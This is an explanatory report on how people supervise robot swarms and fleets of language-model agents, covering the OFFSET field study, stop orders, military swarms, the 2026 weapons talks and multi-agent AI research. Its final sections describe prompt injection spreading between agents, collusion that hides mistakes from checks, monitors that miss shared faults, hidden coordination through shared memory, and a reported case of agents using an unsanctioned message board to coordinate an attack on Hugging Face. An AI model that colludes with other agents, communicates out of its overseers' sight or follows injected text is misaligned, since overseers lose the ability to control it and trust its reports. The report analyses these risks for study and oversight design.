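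The operator can also command the whole group through a goal or a boundary. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marks regions of interest on a virtual map, and each robot steers so that the share of time the swarm spends in each region comes to match the importance the operator gave it. For example, if the operator gives the north 60% of the importance and the south 40%, but the drones have spent only half their time in the north, they move north. The operator can give the same command to five drones or 500.

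An operator's control can help or hinder a swarm, depending on the conditions. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reviews earlier experiments in which swarms foraged best without an operator in simple surroundings, but needed one among obstacles and narrow passages. Performance fell when operators intervened too much to let the automation work, although heavy intervention helped when the swarm had wrong or incomplete information.

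Designers can't always tell in advance how much human help a swarm will need. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots built to explore underground with very little human input. At their first competition, the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations, and the supervisor had to step in. That work grew with the number of robots.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

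The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes after studying the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for clues, hazards and people.

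The commander worked indoors in a virtual reality headset and couldn't see the real vehicles. A typical command was "survey this building". The commander could name particular vehicles, name a labelled group, or let a central program called the dispatcher choose suitable vehicles nearby. Each vehicle then planned its own route, but the system was only partly a swarm because the dispatcher often assigned the work. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander's job was like a quarterback's in American football, choosing a play and making small adjustments.

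The two people who took turns as commander had both helped develop the system. Adams and colleagues collected data in twelve shifts. Rain forced four of the shifts into a hotel conference room, with only simulated vehicles. On the main days in the mock town, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles available and added at least 30 simulated ones.

To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks used these recordings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload, and the researchers combined the estimates into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

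| Period | Usable scores | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve shifts | 12,181 | 377 (3.1%) |
| Visitors' day, while visitors watched | 432 | 70 (16.2%) |
| Same shift, after most visitors had left | 1,216 | 57 (4.7%) |

(The paper gives the overall rate as 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal scores instead of all the scores.)

On visitors' day, the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. When vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, the commander sent extra orders to free them instead of waiting for them to free themselves.

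The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came on another day, when the team had so far sent up only two real drones, so the number of drones was clearly not the main cause. The radio network kept failing, and the commander was trying to get the system working again. One commander also described feeling "red lined" when he couldn't trust the dispatcher and had to pick vehicles by hand. At one point, the dispatcher might have launched real drones near the safety crew when he wanted only simulated ones.

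The scores are rough, partly because the neural networks had been trained on a laboratory task with a single simulated aircraft. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of this job, from a model of that same task. The noise meter failed in every shift. Stress also seems to have raised the scores for physical effort.

The study is convincing evidence that an expert can direct a swarm of this size when most of the work is automatic. It doesn't show that one person can run the swarm alone, because other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander what to do next. It also doesn't show how a newcomer would cope, or how much harder the job would be if the drones had to recognise real people instead of printed tags. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team's test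 at the same exercise, with a single operator and more than 150 vehicles.

The operator's workload also depends on how the swarm's size has been changing. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, people tended to report a higher workload after a small drop, as if the effort of the larger group lingered, and a lower workload after a small rise. Both effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Watching clips is much simpler than commanding a mission, but the result suggests that losing a few drones may not immediately make the operator's job easier.

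### Why a second command can come too soon

A swarm can perform better if its operator delays a command, an effect that Sycara and her colleagues (2016) call neglect benevolence. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) attributes this to the time a swarm needs to stabilise after one instruction before it is ready for the next.

Suppose an operator has told some scattered drones to gather and now wants to send them through a gap 150 metres away. At 5 metres per second, the trip takes 30 seconds. The drones can enter the gap only when all of them are within 10 metres of the group's centre, and the furthest is now 80 metres from it. That distance halves every 10 seconds while the group stays in place, but only every 40 seconds while it travels, because the drones then have less speed to spare for moving closer together.

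Getting from 80 metres to 10 takes three halvings. If the operator waits $T$ seconds before sending the second command, the time until the group can enter the gap is

$$T + \max(30,\ 120 - 4T).$$

| Wait before the second command (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 22.5 | 52.5 |
| 30 | 60 |
| 60 | 90 |

Sending the command at once takes more than twice as long overall as waiting 22.5 seconds before sending it. A group that sets off too early may also split, because drones on opposite sides of an obstacle can lose contact.

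Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) that waiting before sending a command can help in a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to send it. This doesn't mean that waiting helps every swarm. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (2015) that people can learn to send commands close to the best moment, and that showing them how near the robots were to agreement helped.

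A slow link makes the mistake more likely. An operator who sees the swarm as it was several seconds ago may think it has ignored an order and send another while the drones are still responding to the first. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, found that delay made it harder for people to guide a swarm to targets. A display that predicted the swarm's motion helped remove the effect.

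### Does a stop order reach every unit?

In an emergency, the operator can't wait for the group to settle, and an order must reach every drone. If drones miss 40% of broadcasts at random, an order sent five times will almost always reach any particular drone, but in a swarm of 100 there is a 64% chance that at least one drone misses all five broadcasts. Sending the order ten times cuts that chance to about 1%, though long outages would raise it.

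Drones can relay a landing order to one another, which helps it reach those behind a hill. Each drone should check the order's signature before obeying it, or a hostile unit could ground the whole swarm with a forged order. The operator also needs a reply from every drone, because silence could mean that a drone has landed or that it never heard the order.

An order to stop a swarm often depends on the equipment that has just failed. On a windy day at Fort Campbell, older drones began falling soon after launch. The commander's display had stopped receiving data from the vehicles, and the commander couldn't send orders until someone restored it. The first attempt to recall the drones came about six minutes after launch. The ARPANET's engineers had the same difficulty in 1980, when they had to send their repair through the network that had failed.

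A drone that has lost contact can't receive a command to stop. One way round this is to make permission expire. The operator regularly broadcasts "carry on", and any drone that hasn't heard it for 30 seconds stops by itself. The drawback is that anyone with a jammer can stop the swarm.

Units that learn while they work may also learn from being stopped. If an operator often stops a drone over a road, the drone earns less reward there and may learn to avoid the road, or to avoid whatever prompts the operator to stop it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined "safe interruptibility" for a single learning agent, meaning roughly that interruptions don't change what it learns to do. In 2017 El Mahdi El Mhamdi and others extended the idea to several agents, which can also learn from interruptions to one another. For example, a second drone might learn to rely on the first one halting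 at the road. For units that learn separately, they proposed detecting interruptions and leaving the affected experience out of training. Units with fixed policies don't learn from interruptions during operation, but their training could still have taught them to rely on one another in ways that a stop would disrupt.

### What a safe stop is

"Stop" can mean several things, and the safest depends on the unit.

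| Order | Drone | Router |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers until its battery runs low | Keeps using its current routing table, which goes out of date |
| Withdraw | Flies home or to a landing site | Tells its neighbours to use other routes, then shuts down |
| Cut power | Falls | Loses packets until its neighbours notice |

For a drone over a crowd, landing on the spot could be worse than flying on for a minute. Hovering gives the operator time to think, but it needs working position sensors and enough battery. A ground robot can usually stop where it is. By default, the OFFSET team's drones flew back to the launch area when they finished a task, while its ground robots waited in place.

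A single router can safely leave the network if the others have room for its traffic. Stopping all the routers at once would cut off everyone who depends on the network, including the engineers trying to repair it. If the problem comes from a learned policy, it is safer to freeze learning and return to an older policy, so that packets keep moving.

A drone that loses contact has to follow a rule somebody chose before it left. A search drone could finish photographing its current strip and then fly home, since its pictures are useless until somebody sees them. For a drone carrying medicine to a patient, it may be better to complete the delivery. A rule that suits one drone may not suit the whole swarm, because a drone that flies home can break the radio link between those still working.

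The choice is much more serious for armed drones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes weapons that switch to autonomous operation when they lose their operator, so that they can still complete the mission. A central concern in the paper is how armed drones behave when they lose contact with the swarm or its leader. A drone that keeps its permission to attack after losing contact can't be called back, so any limit on it has to be on board at launch. *GURU* (2026) reports that another DARPA programme, CODE, tested teams of aircraft under one mission commander with communications switched off and satellite positioning unavailable.

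### What military swarms decide for themselves

Most public information about swarms in combat comes from companies and officials with a reason to promote them. In the Ukrainian systems described so far, people usually choose the targets and the drones divide some of the work among themselves. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, gives several examples.

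| System | What people decide | What the drones do | Main source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Sine Engineering, Ukraine) | The area and the targets | Find their way there, communicate and wait for instructions | The company and one Ukrainian operator |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | The target, found with a scout drone | Carry out the attack | Press reports and the company |
| Nemyx (Auterion, United States) | The targets | Coordinate the attack and replace lost drones | The company and a US government video |
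| V2U (Russia) | An order of attack set in advance | Follow the order, and take over if an earlier drone misses | The Straits Times |

The Russian system shows that a group needs little communication to act together. But an error can spread, because a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn and draw the others after it. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, also uses a preset order when fired in groups. With a fixed order, people make more of the decisions beforehand, but they can't tell from the order alone whether each drone will recognise its target correctly.

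Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, told AFP that its technology had been in combat use since April 2024. He also said that nobody could yet trust the technology to judge whether a target mattered, and that people should still make that decision, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). In the same May 2026 report, the deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces called the country's swarm projects "not yet large-scale".

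The head of The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, went further and called swarms "completely overrated". His company develops autonomy for drones, and he thinks focusing on swarms distracts from making every kind of weapon fully autonomous. His remark is a useful check on his competitors' claims, but he has a commercial interest too. It also shows that swarming and autonomy, which people often confuse, are separate issues, since a lone drone can choose its own target and a person can choose every target for a large swarm.

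### Can a commander foresee enough?

International humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction lets attackers aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

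Critics argue that a commander can't follow these rules without knowing what the weapon will do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. How a swarm divides up targets can also depend on which drone detects something first and which messages get through. Wood and colleagues add that a swarm's reasoning may be so unlike a person's that nobody can supervise it during an attack or easily explain its actions afterwards.

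The usual reply is that the law has never required commanders to foresee every detail. An artillery commander doesn't know where each shell will land, but does know how widely shells scatter, and answers for firing them near a village. In the same way, a commander answers for launching a swarm and for setting limits such as its area, its flying time and the kinds of object it may attack. Wood and colleagues note that some weapons have selected their final target within limits set by people for decades.

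This reply is sound when the limits are tight enough that anything the swarm might do within them would be lawful. It may not matter which drone attacks which ship in a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships, but the choice of target matters a great deal in a town. A boundary keeps the drones inside an area, and run-time assurance can enforce it on board, but neither distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

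The comparison with artillery also holds only if somebody has measured how the weapon behaves. Tests with ten drones may reveal little about how 20 would behave, or how ten would behave after losing half their messages. A road that was empty when the commander approved the attack may also be full of refugees half an hour later, so a long flying time makes the commander's judgement less reliable even if the drones work perfectly.

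A swarm raises a proportionality problem that a single weapon does not. Suppose ten drones each destroy a different vehicle on the roads around a hospital. Each drone might correctly estimate that its own strike would do little harm to civilians, while the ten strikes together block every ambulance. Somebody has to judge the combined effect, and a drone with only local information can't. The obvious person is the commander who launched the swarm, who must then be able to estimate how many strikes will happen and how close together.

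A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone predicted it. Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because it usually depends on what a person intended or knew, or on a risk they ignored. A commander who launches an untested swarm over a town could be guilty. If every limit on the swarm was reasonable and the drones still did something nobody had expected, the state may owe compensation without any individual having committed a crime.

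### What states decided in November 2026

The main forum for this dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. A group of government experts had discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty for years and adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November.

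Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts were given two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". There was no agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, but she said that binding rules were still possible.

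About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Decisions need consensus, so a single objection was enough to block it. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia also drew out the talks, while Ukraine, though developing swarms itself, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol. Some observers now think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports.

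The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. The effect on swarms would depend largely on what "unpredictable" means. Banning every weapon whose individual movements nobody can predict would rule out almost every swarm, but a swarm with tested and enforced limits might be allowed if the ban covered only weapons whose effects nobody can keep within known limits. Delegates had disagreed about this earlier in 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that a draft had dropped wording on predictability, and one delegation's demand to prohibit unpredictable systems.

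### Civilian swarms and shared networks

A civilian swarm usually has one owner, so it is easier to hold someone responsible. If a delivery drone injures someone, the victim can claim against the company without proving which of its drones sent a wrong message. US rules for small drones make the pilot directly responsible for a flight and don't allow one pilot to fly several at once without special permission. Those rules suit a pilot who can watch one aircraft but fit badly with the future Adams describes in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, where delivery companies will need a single person responsible for many drones. It would be unfair to blame that person for a collision that happened faster than anyone could react, because the company that chose the software and the number of drones had more control over the risk.

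The manufacturer may also be liable. A new European Union directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 2026. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if the product's complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the victim to prove, which could help people injured by a swarm.

Dividing blame requires good records. In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders directed the swarm at the same time, and the log didn't record who sent each order. One of them said it was sometimes hard to tell whose actions had caused an event near the boundary between their areas. Nobody was hurt, but after an accident an investigator would have needed to know who sent each order and what messages each drone had received.

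When units have different owners, each owner normally answers only for its own. The blame for YouTube's outage in 2008, for example, could be divided among Pakistan's government, Pakistan Telecom, its provider and the networks that accepted the false route. A network that loses traffic this way often has no contract with the one that caused the loss, and may have to sue in another country. Many network operators have signed up to MANRS, a set of voluntary norms that asks them to check their customers' route announcements, but they can't force others to join.

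Harm can occur without anyone making a mistake. If several companies' routers each choose the fastest path and together slow everyone down, as in Braess's paradox, a court would find no faulty router and no broken promise. The same could happen if rival delivery fleets filled a narrow air corridor while obeying every safety rule. Compensation is a poor remedy because nobody is clearly responsible for paying it. The owners would have to agree on new rules for sharing the network or airspace, or a regulator would have to impose them.

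## Do fleets of language-model agents raise the same problems?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It becomes an agent when other software lets it use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model repeatedly reads its task and the results so far, then chooses the next tool to use. Like a drone's policy in a Dec-POMDP, its policy turns past observations into the next action. Companies now run many such agents on one task and often call the result a swarm.

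### One coordinator or none

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an "Agent Swarm" as a hierarchy in which a single orchestrator plans the task, creates helpers called subagents and combines their answers. Roboticists, by contrast, use "swarm" for a group that coordinates without a central controller.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers a product of this kind under its Kimi brand. In one company example, a user wants the top three video creators in each of 100 niche subjects, and the orchestrator creates 100 subagents to search in parallel. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach who "sees the whole field", and explains that Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, not the subagents. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* gives the current limits as 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, which are the company's own figures. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based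 Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) rates the evidence for 300 subagents slightly below that for an earlier version with 100.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has no orchestrator. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents, which write posts, comment on them and vote.

| | Kimi's Agent Swarm | Moltbook |
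|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Distributed: each subagent reads its own search results and files | Distributed: each agent reads posts for itself |
| Acting | Distributed: each subagent uses its own tools | Distributed: each agent posts, comments and votes |
| Deciding | Mostly central: the orchestrator divides the task and writes the final answer | Distributed: each agent chooses what to write |

Each of Kimi's subagents chooses its own steps within its part of the task. But the orchestrator coordinates them, so the product is closer to a warehouse with a central planner than to a flock.

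Moltbook is distributed in all three respects, although every post goes through one website. It is therefore a good example of agents without a coordinator, but it may not be a swarm, because a swarm's units must also coordinate and it isn't clear that Moltbook's agents do. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the agents may only imitate the surface of human discussion, without sustained exchanges. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) asks whether the network's structure comes from the agents' interaction or from central promotion, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes a dispute about human involvement.

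### How the agents differ from routers and drones

Language-model agents exchange ordinary text, whereas routers and drones mostly exchange addresses and numbers. Text can express almost anything but has no fixed format, which rules out some of the defences that work for drones. A drone can sort its neighbours' reported heights and discard the extremes, but an agent can't sort five written explanations of a software fault that way. Agents also lose information when they communicate in text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents working together have to compress what they know into messages, while a single agent keeps its whole history in one place.

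Agents also have a much wider range of possible actions. A router chooses among a few links and a drone chooses a velocity, but an agent that can run code can do anything its computer and passwords allow, from correcting a spelling mistake to deleting a database. An engineer can tell two drones to stay 2 metres apart, but no similar number measures how close an agent is to doing harm, so designers limit what it can access. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and data it can use.

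Such limits may hold for each agent but not for the group. A system called CaMeL uses a separate program to control where an agent's data can go, even if hostile text has misled the model. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's guarantee for single agents doesn't hold when one agent calls another as a tool.

Fleets often consist of copies of one model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, explain that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies. The copies share faults, as drones with the same software do, so a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make.

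Kimi claims its product "avoids groupthink structurally". Keeping subagents apart can stop one from repeating another's mistake, but it doesn't help if they all misread a sentence the same way. A fleet can mix different models instead, though these may have different habits. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to coordinate without prior agreement, and found that arbitrary conventions led to poor coordination with other agents.

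The most important difference is that a message can change a language-model agent's aims. A drone that receives a false position report misjudges where its neighbour is, but it still tries to avoid a collision. A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text, so it may mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction. Attacks that exploit this confusion are called prompt injection. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which hostile content in shared files reached 60–80% of the agents within eight handoffs.

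The defences against Byzantine units assume a limit on how many units are hostile. But an agent that adopts a hostile instruction can pass it on under its own valid signature, so the number of hostile agents can grow during the task.

### Combining partial information

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents without a coordinator can combine information when each has only part of it. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 copies of a model, which could exchange messages or share files. For comparison, they gave one agent all the data. The table shows how often agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the right answer. The simple tasks included finding the largest number in a set, and the hard ones included sorting the whole set.

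| Agents in the fleet | Simple tasks: one agent with all the data | Simple tasks: fleet | Hard tasks: one agent with all the data | Hard tasks: fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, gave the right answer 61.2% of the time in pairs and 18.1% in fleets of 100. Coordination accounts for only part of that drop, because larger fleets also had more data to process, which made the tasks harder for a single agent too. Compared with a single agent given the same amount of data, two agents succeeded about 85% as often on simple tasks, and 100 agents half as often.

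Many agents answered too early, including one that had contacted only 28 of the 100 agents. In other runs, agents received all the data and still gave a wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620. Sharing every observation would let ideal units act as one agent, but these agents couldn't always use what they received.

In some fleets, one agent also became the coordinator without being appointed. When 20 agents had to find the largest number, nearly all the messages went to agent 0, which collected the results. This worked well for a simple task, but on hard tasks such leaders had too much data to process and made the results worse.

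The experiment covered only three open models, all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. It also left out fleets with an assigned coordinator.

### Does a coordinator contain errors?

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of up to four on six sets of tasks, using nine models. They gave every design the same tools and a similar computing budget. In one team design, an orchestrator directed the other agents, and in another, the agents debated as equals until they agreed.

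| Task | One agent | With an orchestrator | As equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Correcting software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news, but planning in Minecraft doesn't. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and made the wall. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see. Across all six sets of tasks, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average.

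Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification, a measure of the extra computing caused by failures of coordination, at 17.2 for agents that worked separately, 7.8 for groups of equals and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator, compared with 1 for a single agent. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, as teams typically had only 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's error rate. Error amplification also didn't significantly predict performance once they accounted for other factors. The results therefore give weak support to the idea that an orchestrator limits the spread of errors, and the table doesn't show that teams with an orchestrator generally do better than groups of equals.

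Agents without a hierarchy may cope better with damaged messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which flat groups completed 53% of their tasks when messages were faulty, while hierarchies and chains of agents completed about 3%. In the flat groups, the evidence could arrive by other paths. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, because an orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake only if the subagent's report reaches it.

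The orchestrator can also make the mistake itself. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 219 failures in which the last step produced the wrong answer even though the agents had supplied useful signals. Gao and colleagues likewise found that orchestrators were worse at combining results than at dividing the task or assigning the parts.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

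Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, two agents may edit the same file and one may overwrite the other's work.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two customers' assistants keep outbidding each other.
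- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Sellers' agents might keep prices high together, for example.

Routers and drones also miscoordinate and come into conflict, but collusion needs more attention in language-model fleets. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without sending each other messages. Collusion could also undermine safety checks, since an agent that a company uses to inspect another's work might help hide mistakes.

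The report by Hammond and colleagues also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security between agents. Several apply to older networks. The ARPANET's oscillating routes were an example of destabilising dynamics, and network effects spread its faulty updates. Selection pressures are less familiar. If customers prefer agents that bargain ruthlessly, developers may produce more of them.

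Sorting failures by the agents' goals leaves out some failures, such as an agent that answers 619 instead of 620 but has the right goal and may have cooperated perfectly. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence or vulnerability can matter more than goals. Their classification helps people look for risks, but doesn't measure how likely each one is.

### Could a group have abilities that its members lack?

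Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their argument for a "patchwork AGI" runs as follows:

1. Each agent is good at some tasks and bad at others.
2. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one very capable model, so companies will build many of them.
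3. Shared communication standards let agents find one another and delegate work.
4. A group can therefore do tasks that no member can do alone.
5. If those tasks become varied enough, the group has general ability although no member does.

In their example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator writes the report. They think general ability could also arise without an orchestrator, if agents borrowed or bought skills from one another.

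The fourth step is plausible for work that divides well, as the results for financial analysis suggest. But dividing a task doesn't always help, and copies of one model differ only in their tools and instructions. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that rate on more tasks, which weakens the case for a patchwork.

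Even if no group of agents ever reaches AGI, safety tests of each agent separately can miss an ability that appears only when the agents work together, just as checking each router in Braess's network misses the delay they jointly cause. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

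### Are these fleets easier to inspect?

A fleet of software agents is easier to investigate than a drone swarm because its owner can record every message and tool call. After a drone accident, investigators may have to recover damaged computers and work out which radio messages arrived. An orchestrator also gives the owner one place to check plans and pause work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents could be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because people can regulate the agents' visible exchanges instead of trying to understand one model's internal workings.

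This is a strong argument for a fleet with one owner, but a complete record may be too long to use. At one minute per step, a person would need about 67 hours to review 4,000 steps. Automatic monitors can select steps for review, but a monitor that uses the same model as the agents may miss the same faults they do. Pausing the orchestrator may leave its subagents running, so the owner has to track every process the fleet has started.

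Agents can also communicate in places their owner isn't watching. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and shared storage for notes, which they presented to each agent as its own. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents. They conclude that shared storage is a communication channel, and recommend separating and logging it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

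Agents are harder to inspect when they have different owners. Moltbook's operators can record every post, but each agent's private instructions and other tools may be on its owner's computer. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, and keeping a permanent record of its transactions. They warn that this would require some central infrastructure, and that anyone who gained control of it, including a powerful group of agents, could disable the safeguards.
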